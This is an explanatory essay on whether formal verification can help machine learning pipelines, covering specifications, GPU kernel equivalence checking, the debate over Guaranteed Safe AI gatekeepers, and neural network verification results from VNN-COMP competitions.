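# Are formal methods too theoretical to help modern machine learning pipelines?

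## Formal methods, machine learning pipelines and GPU kernels

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer system must do and checking that it does. Chip designers use them routinely on circuits, and programmers have used them on device drivers, aircraft controllers and other software where bugs have serious consequences. A machine learning pipeline is everything that produces and runs a model: the code that handles the data, the training program, the compilers, the serving software, the model itself, and the GPU kernels, which are the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. Readers need some vocabulary from both fields to follow the disagreement about how much formal methods can do for such pipelines.

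### Specification, proof and test

Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers:

```
max(a, b):
    if a >= b: return a
    else:      return b
```

A specification is a precise statement of the property a system must have. Here it requires the result m to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a function returning |a| + |b| would pass. Course notes from the University of Maryland describe the same mistake in a program meant to return two numbers with the smaller one first. The natural specification, that the first output is no larger than the second, is also satisfied by a method that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 and 42.

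Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification for all inputs and executions that the assumptions cover. For max, the proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the function returns a, which is at least a, at least b, and one of the inputs. Otherwise b is larger, and the function returns b, which meets the same conditions. Every pair of numbers falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers them all. A test of ten pairs checks only ten of the 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible pairs of 32-bit integers, and the tester hopes that the rest behave the same way.

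Suppose a function should return the larger of two integers, a and b, and the programmer writes the comparison as a − b >= 0 instead of a >= b. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, and ten tests with small numbers all pass. But on a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around, 2,000,000,000 minus −2,000,000,000 gives −294,967,296, so the function returns the smaller number. An attempt to prove the function correct exposes the bug if it models the machine's integers, because the proof fails at this comparison. If it models integers of unlimited size, the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the bug. The integer model is part of the trusted base, which is everything a proof takes for granted. The trusted base usually also includes the compiler and the program that checks the proof.

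A verifier is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares a faulty program correct. It is complete if it can prove every correct program in its stated class. Soundness alone is not enough, because a tool that rejects every program is sound but useless. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) illustrates the tension between soundness and completeness with a shopping receipt of four items that come to €14.20. Suppose the shopper has €15 and rounds each price up to a whole euro to keep the sums easy. Rounding up can never hide an overspend, so the method is sound, but the estimate is €16, which wrongly suggests that the shopper cannot afford the items. Rounding up to the next half euro gives €15 and avoids the false alarm, but the sums are slightly harder.

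Results by Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice rule out an automatic tool that gives a correct answer for every possible program. Much of the work of building a verifier is therefore choosing what to give up, and tool builders often narrow the class of programs. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, prove their verifier complete only for kernels whose thread counts, array sizes and branches do not depend on the data.

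### The main techniques and the work they leave to people

Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks the specification. "Model" here means a simplified description of the system, such as two processes competing for a lock, not a machine learning model. Someone has to write the model and the specification, but the search is then automatic, although there can be too many states for any computer to visit. Urban describes the method as sound and complete with respect to the model, but the model may not match the software.

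Symbolic execution runs a program on variables instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. For max(a, b), it follows both branches and produces "a, provided a ≥ b" and "b, provided a < b". *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) gives an example with two programs, one that computes t = x + y and returns t · t, and another that returns x · x + 2 · x · y + y · y. Run symbolically, they yield $(x+y)^2$ and $x^2+2xy+y^2$. An algebra program simplifies the difference to zero, so the two programs agree on all inputs. Proving that two programs compute the same function is called equivalence checking. It takes little human effort because the simpler program replaces a written specification. The difficulty is that the formulas grow as programs get longer.

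An SMT solver is a tool that automatically checks whether a logical formula over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. It is usually used to search for a counterexample, such as values with a ≥ b for which the returned a is smaller than b. If the solver finds that no such values exist, that case of the proof is done. For the subtraction version of max, with 32-bit integers in the formula, it would return a specific pair of inputs on which the function fails. On some formulas, the solver runs out of time or returns "unknown".

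People rarely write those formulas by hand. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the conditions next to the code, and the tool translates them into formulas for an SMT solver. For max, the specification is enough. A loop usually also needs an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, and finding a good one can take longer than writing the loop. The introductory guide to Dafny says that the burden of writing bug-free code becomes that of writing bug-free annotations, but argues that annotations are easier to get right.

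Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Agda require the most work from their users. They check every step of a proof and can handle almost any precise mathematical statement, but someone has to supply the proof. Driscoll and colleagues used Agda to prove a central lemma about their own verifier, that the order in which it steps through the threads doesn't affect the formulas it produces. Traditionally, experts spent months writing proofs. That is changing, and *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) mentions ProofWright, a tool in which a language model writes the Rocq proofs.

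### From raw data to a running model

A pipeline begins with data preparation scripts, which collect text or images, filter them and convert them into arrays of numbers. The training code then defines the layers of the network and repeats a loop many times. Each pass through the loop runs a batch of data through the network, measures the error, calculates how the error would change with each of the network's internal numbers, and adjusts those numbers to reduce it.

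A large model does not fit on one processor, so engineers write a plan, part code and part configuration, that splits the training across many machines. The plan assigns each machine a share of the data, some of the layers or a slice of a single matrix, and sets when the machines exchange results. The final result is meant to match what a single machine would compute if it were large enough to do all the training itself.

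A compiler turns the training code's operations, such as "multiply these matrices, then normalize each row", into lower-level code, merging and reordering steps for speed. Driscoll and colleagues point out that XLA, the compiler for Google's JAX framework, requires array sizes in advance so that it can optimize aggressively. This restriction also helps verifiers.

The arithmetic happens in GPU kernels. Vu and Tan attribute nearly all of a large language model's computation to a few dozen operators, including matrix multiplication, attention and normalization. Programmers rewrite these operators for each new chip, number format and framework. After training, serving software such as vLLM or SGLang loads the model, batches users' requests and calls kernels to answer them. The two packages each ship their own version of the same normalization kernel.

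Everything up to this point is code written by a person, a compiler or a language model. The trained model is different, as Urban shows by writing out a toy network as an ordinary program. Its first computed value is −0.31 times one input plus 0.99 times the other, minus 0.63, and a later line replaces the value with zero if it is negative. The rest of the program repeats this pattern, with 18 such constants in all. A person chose the program's structure, but training produced the constants, and no one picked −0.31 or could say what it is for. A large language model has billions of such numbers, organized by a comparatively short piece of code.

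### How a GPU runs a kernel

A GPU kernel is a function that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at once. Matrix multiplication is a convenient example. Each cell of the result C combines one row of A with one column of B, $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$, and no cell depends on any other. The simplest kernel gives each cell its own thread. In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, it looks like this for matrices with n rows and n columns:

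```
__global__ void matmul(float *A, float *B, float *C, int n) {
    int i = threadIdx.y + blockDim.y * blockIdx.y;   // row of C
    int j = threadIdx.x + blockDim.x * blockIdx.x;   // column of C
    if (i < n && j < n) {
        float sum = 0;
        for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
            sum += A[i*n + k] * B[k*n + j];
        C[i*n + j] = sum;
    }
}
```

Every thread runs this same code and differs only in its position, which the first two lines turn into a row and a column. The main processor launches the kernel as a grid of thread blocks. Within each block, the hardware runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members execute the same instruction together. A typical block for this kernel has 32 by 32 threads, or 32 warps. The blocks may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, and NVIDIA's *Programming Model* says that, with some exceptions, a thread should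 not depend on results from another block.

Suppose n is 1,000. Blocks of width 32 do not divide 1,000 evenly, so the launch needs 32 blocks in each direction, or 1,048,576 threads for a million cells. The `if` line keeps the 48,576 surplus threads idle. Without it, the thread for row 0, column 1,000 would compute a meaningless sum and store it at position 1,000 of C. Rows and columns count from zero, so that position is the first cell of row 1, where a thread in another block is storing the correct value. This is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without ordering and at least one writes, so the result can depend on timing. The effects can also go beyond a wrong cell, because under NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Memory Model* a program with a data race has undefined behavior, meaning that the language places no requirements on what the program does.

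With the `if` in place, the threads need no coordination because only one thread writes each cell. Boehm (2022) makes the same point about a similar kernel in *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*. The kernel is also slow because of how it uses memory. Each thread has its own registers. Each block has shared memory, a small, fast scratchpad that all its threads can use and that disappears when the block finishes. Global memory is large and comparatively slow; every thread can reach it, and its contents last from one launch to the next. Driscoll and colleagues give sizes of 48 to 256 kilobytes for a block's shared memory and gigabytes for global memory. In the kernel above, a thousand threads each load the same entry of A from global memory.

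A faster kernel has each block copy a 32-by-32 tile of A and another of B into shared memory, with each thread copying one number from each. All the threads then work from the copies, do their part of the sums, and go on to the next pair of tiles. Requests to global memory fall by a factor of 32. But the threads depend on one another, and a fast thread might read a number that another thread has not yet copied. To prevent this, the programmer inserts a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another. In CUDA, the barrier for a block is `__syncthreads()`. The tiled kernel needs one after the copying and another before the next tiles overwrite the old ones. Leaving out either creates a data race, which may never cause a visible error on the programmer's own GPU. Adding barriers everywhere would prevent these races but slow the kernel down.

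After someone has written the tiled kernel, the plain one can still serve as the reference implementation, a simple, trusted program that defines the result the optimized program should give. Programmers mostly compare the two by differential testing, which means running both on sampled inputs and checking that the outputs agree within a tolerance. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the two kernels agree on every input.

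The CUDA compiler first translates source code into PTX, which NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes as the instruction set of an abstract processor. A second program, `ptxas`, then translates PTX into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. Finn (2026), in *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, traced a small kernel, which adds two lists of numbers, through both steps. In PTX, finding the memory address of one list element takes three instructions: one marks the list as lying in global memory, one multiplies the element's index by four (the bytes in each number), and one adds the result to the list's starting address. In the machine code for an RTX 4090, one instruction replaces all three.

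Vu and Tan chose to work on PTX because it is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents publicly, and because kernels written in different languages compile to it. Triton, a popular kernel language from OpenAI, compiles to PTX just as CUDA does, so a verifier that works on PTX can compare a Triton kernel with a CUDA one. This approach assumes that `ptxas`, which translates PTX into machine code, is correct.

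## The objection and its five premises

People who doubt that formal methods can do much for machine learning tend to give several reasons at once. Written out as an argument, the objection looks like this:

1. Nobody can write a specification of what people want from a model.
2. Proofs do not scale to networks of modern size.
3. Proofs concern idealized models of arithmetic, hardware and the world.
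4. Proofs cost too much for code that changes every week.
5. The parts of a pipeline that people can verify are not where failures arise, or tests already cover them.

Therefore, formal methods do not help machine learning pipelines.

Each critic discussed below defends some, but not all, of the five premises. Much of the argument predates modern machine learning. Computer scientists made similar complaints about payroll systems and compilers in the 1970s.

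### Program proofs in 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the best-known attack on program verification, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process. Someone explains a proof to colleagues, who rephrase it, generalize it, use it in their own work and sometimes find that it is wrong. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. The proof for even a tiny program can run to dozens of dull pages. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read such proofs, so people could never come to believe them in the same way.

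De Millo and colleagues also had more practical objections. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and they change daily or hourly. Some numerical algorithms had helped engineers build airplanes even though no one knew why they worked or could state when they should, which is largely true of trained networks too. A proof is useful only if the specification and the program are written independently, but in practice programmers keep adjusting each to fit the other. Finally, they saw no reason to think that a proof about one program would carry over to another that differed by a single line.

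In one passage, a programmer feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the program matches its specification, but not how reliable it is or what happens when someone pushes it past its limits. De Millo and colleagues feared that such a message would make people careless. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had already left out special provisions for handling errors because they believed verified programs should not have any. But De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever see the message for a real system, since any large and complex program has flaws.

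They were too pessimistic on that last point. Nora Ammann's early 2025 post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions seL4, an operating system microkernel with a full formal proof, though Ammann adds that such work has taken a great deal of labor. Hardware designers now use verification widely, as the computer scientist Harry Lewis remarked when he was choosing papers for a collection of classics. Lipton himself recounts in *A Polemical Overreach* (2019) that one of Lewis's colleagues wanted Lewis to leave out the 1979 paper because of its "polemical overreach". Leslie Lamport had answered the paper at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*. Looking back, Lamport credits it with excellent observations but thinks it offered a false choice between engineers who ignore verification and a wildly unrealistic version of it that only naive supporters held, though he adds that there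 were quite a few of them.

The argument about unread proofs has lost much of its force. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so a language model can write the proof even if it sometimes makes things up. The objection holds up better for specifications, because people still have to read them and no checker can determine whether a specification captures what they wanted.

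De Millo and colleagues accepted proofs about algorithms, whose specifications are short and can stay the same for centuries, but objected to extending the approach to production software. GPU kernels don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The definition of matrix multiplication doesn't change, but programmers keep rewriting the code that computes it. The complaint that a proof may not survive an edit therefore fully applies to such a kernel, though the one about messy, shifting specifications hardly does.

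### Guarantees about trained models

Specifications are even harder to write for trained models. In *Formal methods + AI*, Galois, a formal methods company, gives the example of a network that must not mistake a stop sign for a tree. The network takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a label, so the specification would have to define which grids show a stop sign. Galois calls defining such properties perhaps the hardest part of verifying a complex model, and observes that machine learning does best in the areas where people lack good definitions. The company also acknowledges that most of the newer methods for verifying networks work only on relatively small ones.

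Zac Hatfield-Dodds is blunter about size in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a popular Python library that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, and he says he quite likes formal verification. But he considers even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the parameters as real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round their numbers, and he thinks conclusions that ignore this rounding are irrelevant to the actual model.

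Some researchers accept that they cannot verify a large network and try to verify its outputs instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts. A world model predicts what would follow from an AI system's output, a safety specification sets out which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. For example, if an AI system that manages an electricity grid proposes switching off a line, the verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, no other line will overload. The line stays on unless the verifier finds a proof.

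Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson made the same point in an August 2024 essay. One of his examples, quoted by Ammann, is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no guarantee about the landing itself, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about starting conditions to make a world model accurate, or confirm that a proof about a machine describes a particular physical machine.

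Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, agrees that its guarantees concern a model of the world but says the model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side, like the shopper who rounds every price up. For instance, predicting exactly how a virus will affect someone would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. To show that the virus cannot infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let it in. The check would wrongly rule out some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the larger screening system she envisions is beyond current technology.

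Dickson had also described the goal as a guaranteed failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the safety specification can include probabilities. In an example from Ammann, a proof might show that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argues in the comments on Ammann's post that engineers should design systems with proof in mind. He and the physicist Max Tegmark had earlier proposed provably safe DNA synthesis machines. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require a proof that a given sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to refuse any sequence missing from an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. This property is far easier to prove, partly because the board would have to judge which sequences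 are safe.

Omohundro has a similar plan for AI systems in general. He agrees that direct proofs about networks like transformers are unlikely to be practical, so he would not restrict how the network computes but would require a proof with every action it proposes. A simple "gatekeeper" program would check the proof and block the action if the check failed.

None of this satisfied Hatfield-Dodds, who called the approach vaporware in the same comments and asked for a demonstration. He also complained that its supporters defend its feasibility by citing closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by citing the dangers of current and near-future AI. The complaint has some merit, since Ammann herself writes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for uses such as power grids and supply chains. Another commenter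 thought "vaporware" was unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and several funded projects were under way.

One of the funders, the British research agency ARIA, has since changed its plans. Its original program, from early 2024, aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. Ammann, who now directs the program, writes in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to tools for AI-assisted modeling and verification, and the program's first application area is cybersecurity. The program still aims for guarantees for AI that controls physical systems, but more of the effort now goes into ordinary software.

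### Three meanings of "help"

On software, the critics and the advocates are not that far apart. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build formally verified tools, and only denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. Much of the dispute depends on what "help" means in the conclusion of the objection. It could mean:

- a guarantee about a model's behavior, for example that a vision network never mistakes a stop sign for a tree
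- a guarantee about one component, for example that a kernel computes the same function as its reference implementation
- bugs found without a guarantee, for example a data race that someone notices while trying to write a proof

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, but it lists proofs that AI-written code and containment measures meet precise specifications among the approaches worth pursuing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives more examples of guarantees about components rather than whole models, such as proofs that a sensitive process stays isolated or that access controls strictly limit what a program can read and write.

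The premises about specifications and scale are mainly reasons to doubt guarantees about a model's behavior, and they apply less to the code that runs the model. Nobody has a definition of a stop sign in pixels, but a matrix product has an exact one-line definition. The size of the network also matters much less for this code. A matrix multiplication kernel takes the network's weights as inputs, so a proof that covers all inputs covers every value the weights could take.

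There are exceptions. A script that should keep only "high-quality" text has no better specification than a chatbot, and a compiler may be large enough to make proofs difficult. But someone could accept everything that Galois and Hatfield-Dodds say about networks and still expect proofs about kernels to work.

Formal methods can help find bugs even without proving that the code is correct. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK in Lean, and sometimes in TLA+, a specification language. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, call the result good news but say it doesn't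 settle whether the code is correct. A checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and when an AI system writes both after reading the code, the 1979 worry about independent origins applies again.

A critic therefore needs the premises about idealization, cost and the source of failures to rule out guarantees about components and the discovery of bugs. Idealization is mostly a problem for guarantees. A proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers can show that two kernels are equal when their actual outputs differ. Idealization matters less in a search for bugs, because a programmer who suspects a data race from a simplified model can check the real code. If the race is there, the simplifications no longer matter. A crude model will still miss some bugs and raise some false alarms.

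The argument about cost is changing quickly. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new excitement about verification mainly to AI coding, because AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand and also make verification faster. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. By November 2026, Keles thought it hard to deny that this had happened, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* mentions one project for which Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq. Keles is optimistic about the field but not much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", since the phrase has many meanings and such systems can still have bugs.

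Kleppmann expects writing the right specification to become the hard part, and Tolmach and Klaus think this is already happening. If so, easier proofs will help most with code whose purpose is easy to state, which includes many kernels.

Even if proofs took no effort, they would be of little use if kernels rarely failed or if ordinary tests caught the failures. Dickson's Mars example relates to this premise, since a mission can fail for reasons unrelated to bugs in the code. Hatfield-Dodds's remark that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda" relates to it too. Both points could be right and still not matter to an engineer who only wants a training run to compute the right numbers. That engineer needs the record of actual failures to see how often faulty kernels, compilers and training code cause trouble and how often tests miss it.

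## Proving properties of trained networks

Researchers have proved properties of trained networks, although the premises about specifications and scale are most convincing for the trained model. They have mostly done this by choosing properties that don't require defining an object such as a stop sign, and networks with far fewer parameters (the numbers set during training) than a large language model.

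### Local robustness

The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Take one input x, such as a photo that both a person and the network label "stop sign". The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to every input x' within a distance ε:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

The distance here is the largest change to any single number in the input. If ε is one step of brightness, each color value can go up one step, down one step or stay the same. A small photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 color values, which allows roughly $10^{1465}$ variants, too many to test.

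People can write this property down because it doesn't require defining a stop sign. It takes one person's label for one photo as given and only requires the network to label nearby images consistently. That also makes the property weak, since a network that labels every image "tree" is locally robust everywhere. A proof for one photo doesn't cover the next photo, or even the same sign with a sticker on it, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot.

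Nobody yet has a formula that takes a prompt and a reply and determines whether the reply is honest or helpful. Honesty depends on how the reply relates to the facts and to what the model has learned about them. Requiring consistency between similar prompts doesn't help much, because adding "not" to a question barely changes the prompt but should often reverse the answer. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that robustness for generative models could mean similar outputs for similar inputs, though they find the properties of such models harder to identify and formalize than those of classifiers. Applying this definition to essays would still require defining what makes two essays similar.

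People can sometimes write a formal specification for a narrow part of honesty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), includes a benchmark called safeNLP, based on a European rule that a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human when someone asks. The benchmark's designers took questions asking whether a chatbot is human, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each question, they drew the smallest box around its rewordings and required a small classifier to recognize every point in the box. They built similar boxes from medical questions. The requirement is exact, and the best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. But nobody has shown that a box contains every way of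 asking its question, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

### Bounds, linear relaxation and case splits

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how verifiers work:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose $x_1$ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and $x_2$ anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the goal is to prove that y is at least 0.7. In a real classifier, y might be the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one, and the goal would be to prove that y is above zero.

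Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y is then 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, and the upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since 0.6 is below 0.7, the method can't prove the property and returns "unknown".

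In fact y never gets as low as 0.6, because the sum equals 1.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.9 and the difference equals 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 1.1. Intervals don't record that both hidden units use the same $x_1$. A verifier that keeps the formulas can simplify y to $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the proof succeeds.

Bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, had to substitute interval bounds for tighter ones inside parts of some digit-recognition networks. This moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that loose are rarely useful.

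Keeping exact formulas is easy only while every ReLU is clearly on or clearly off. Let $x_1$ range from 0.4 to 0.8 instead, with $x_2$ as before. Now $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.2 to 0.4, so $h_2$ is zero for some inputs and positive for others. Linear relaxation deals with this by trapping the bent ReLU function between straight lines. If the value z going into a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

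$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Here the upper line is $\tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2)$. Putting it in place of $h_2$ gives

$$y \;\ge\; (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{2}{3}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.2) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}x_1 + \tfrac{5}{3}x_2 - \tfrac{2}{15}$$

and this is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it comes to about 0.67. Intervals would have given only 0.4, but 0.67 still isn't enough to prove y ≥ 0.7.

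The next step is to split the problem in two. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit is on and $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.8. If $x_1 < x_2$, the unit is off and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is also at least 0.8, so the property holds. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they are too loose, and repeats on each part until every part passes or one yields a counterexample. Given unlimited time, it is complete for ReLU networks. Interval bounds and linear relaxation alone are sound but incomplete.

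The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these techniques. It works backward from the output, replacing each unit with its lines until it has a linear formula in the original inputs, and adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the bounds. If the bounds still don't prove the property, it splits the problem into cases and uses a GPU to compute bounds for thousands of them at once.

The number of possible cases makes it hard to prove properties of a trained network. Each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so $n$ of them can give $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

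*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty doesn't come from a poor choice of algorithm. NP-complete problems are a large family that all have fast general solutions if any one of them does. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a logical formula made of short clauses. One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks uses the same kind of translation, turning each random formula into a network that has a suitable input exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such formula quickly.

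NP-completeness describes the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, at first ignores the ReLU conditions, then repairs the ones that a candidate solution violates. It splits a unit into cases only when repairs keep failing. On networks with 300 ReLUs, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simple problems to four general-purpose SMT solvers and a commercial optimizer, with four hours for each. None solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

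### Results from the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. In the main track of the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN came first with 3,164 solved, or 94%, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks were:

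| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone controller | 275 | stability | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | correct advisories | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 127 | 33 | 200 |
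| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness | 18 | 0 | 18 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, far more than tools could handle before Reluplex, when some were limited to 10 to 20 hidden units. Its size also makes Hatfield-Dodds's remark about verification and size seem a little too sweeping, although he was talking about models with billions of parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's behavior fixed. α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16.

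All 36 solved cases in the traffic sign results are counterexamples, in which a small change to the pixels makes the network change its answer. These are useful to know about, but no tool proved the network robust for any image.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. One such classifier of small color photos (the CIFAR-10 collection) is 83.5% accurate. For 66% of the test photos, the tool α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if any or all color values changed by up to two brightness steps. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to eight steps, the figures are 57% and 35%. With up to 1,000 seconds per photo, α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on about 5% of the 60,000 combinations of photo and network that the benchmark's designer tried. The competition's version of this benchmark includes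 many of those hard cases, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 problems.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track, compared with 24 benchmarks in 2026. Because the problems change, solve rates don't measure progress from one year to the next. Developers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, and it solved 3,108 problems. Writing a strong verifier now takes much less work, although the problem it solves is still NP-complete.

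Verifiers also have bugs. One benchmark hides counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, to catch tools that claim to have proved a false property. On the benchmark's 60 problems, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, another well-known tool, gave eight. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Transformers and language models

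Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the networks that early verifiers handled. Their attention layers compare pieces of the input, called tokens, by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. A function called softmax then uses exponentials to turn the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear pieces, but products and exponentials stay curved however finely it splits them.

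The competition's vision transformers are therefore simplified. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use a normalization step that is easier to verify than the usual one. The networks correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images, and the problems allow each color value to change by just one brightness step.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result is hard to interpret because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so a program that always answered "proved" would have matched ACT's score. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and did not enter the one with hidden counterexamples. Its result may be a real advance, but α,β-CROWN's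 61.5% is safer to rely on.

Much of the newest research tries to tighten the bounds on attention. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjustable linear bounds for the products, while *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) focuses on optimizing the softmax step exactly. Other research deals with text, such as *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which works on fairness certificates that hold when someone replaces words with synonyms.

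*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves facts about the internal workings of pretrained language models, including BERT-tiny and GPT-2. For example, a researcher who sees an attention head give most weight to one token in a sentence might want to know whether it does the same for paraphrases. Softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so the proof can compare them directly and skip the exponentials. In tests on BERT-tiny, a region shaped around five paraphrases of a sentence revealed differences between two attention heads that the usual ε-box around the input could not. This is a sensible way to choose regions for text, but proving a fact about an attention head is still far from proving what a model will tell its users.

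A more radical idea is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyze. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for systematic correspondences between types of transformer and automata, simple machines that move between states as they read their input. Researchers have developed theory about automata for decades, but a proof about an automaton would apply to a language model only if the correspondence held for that model.

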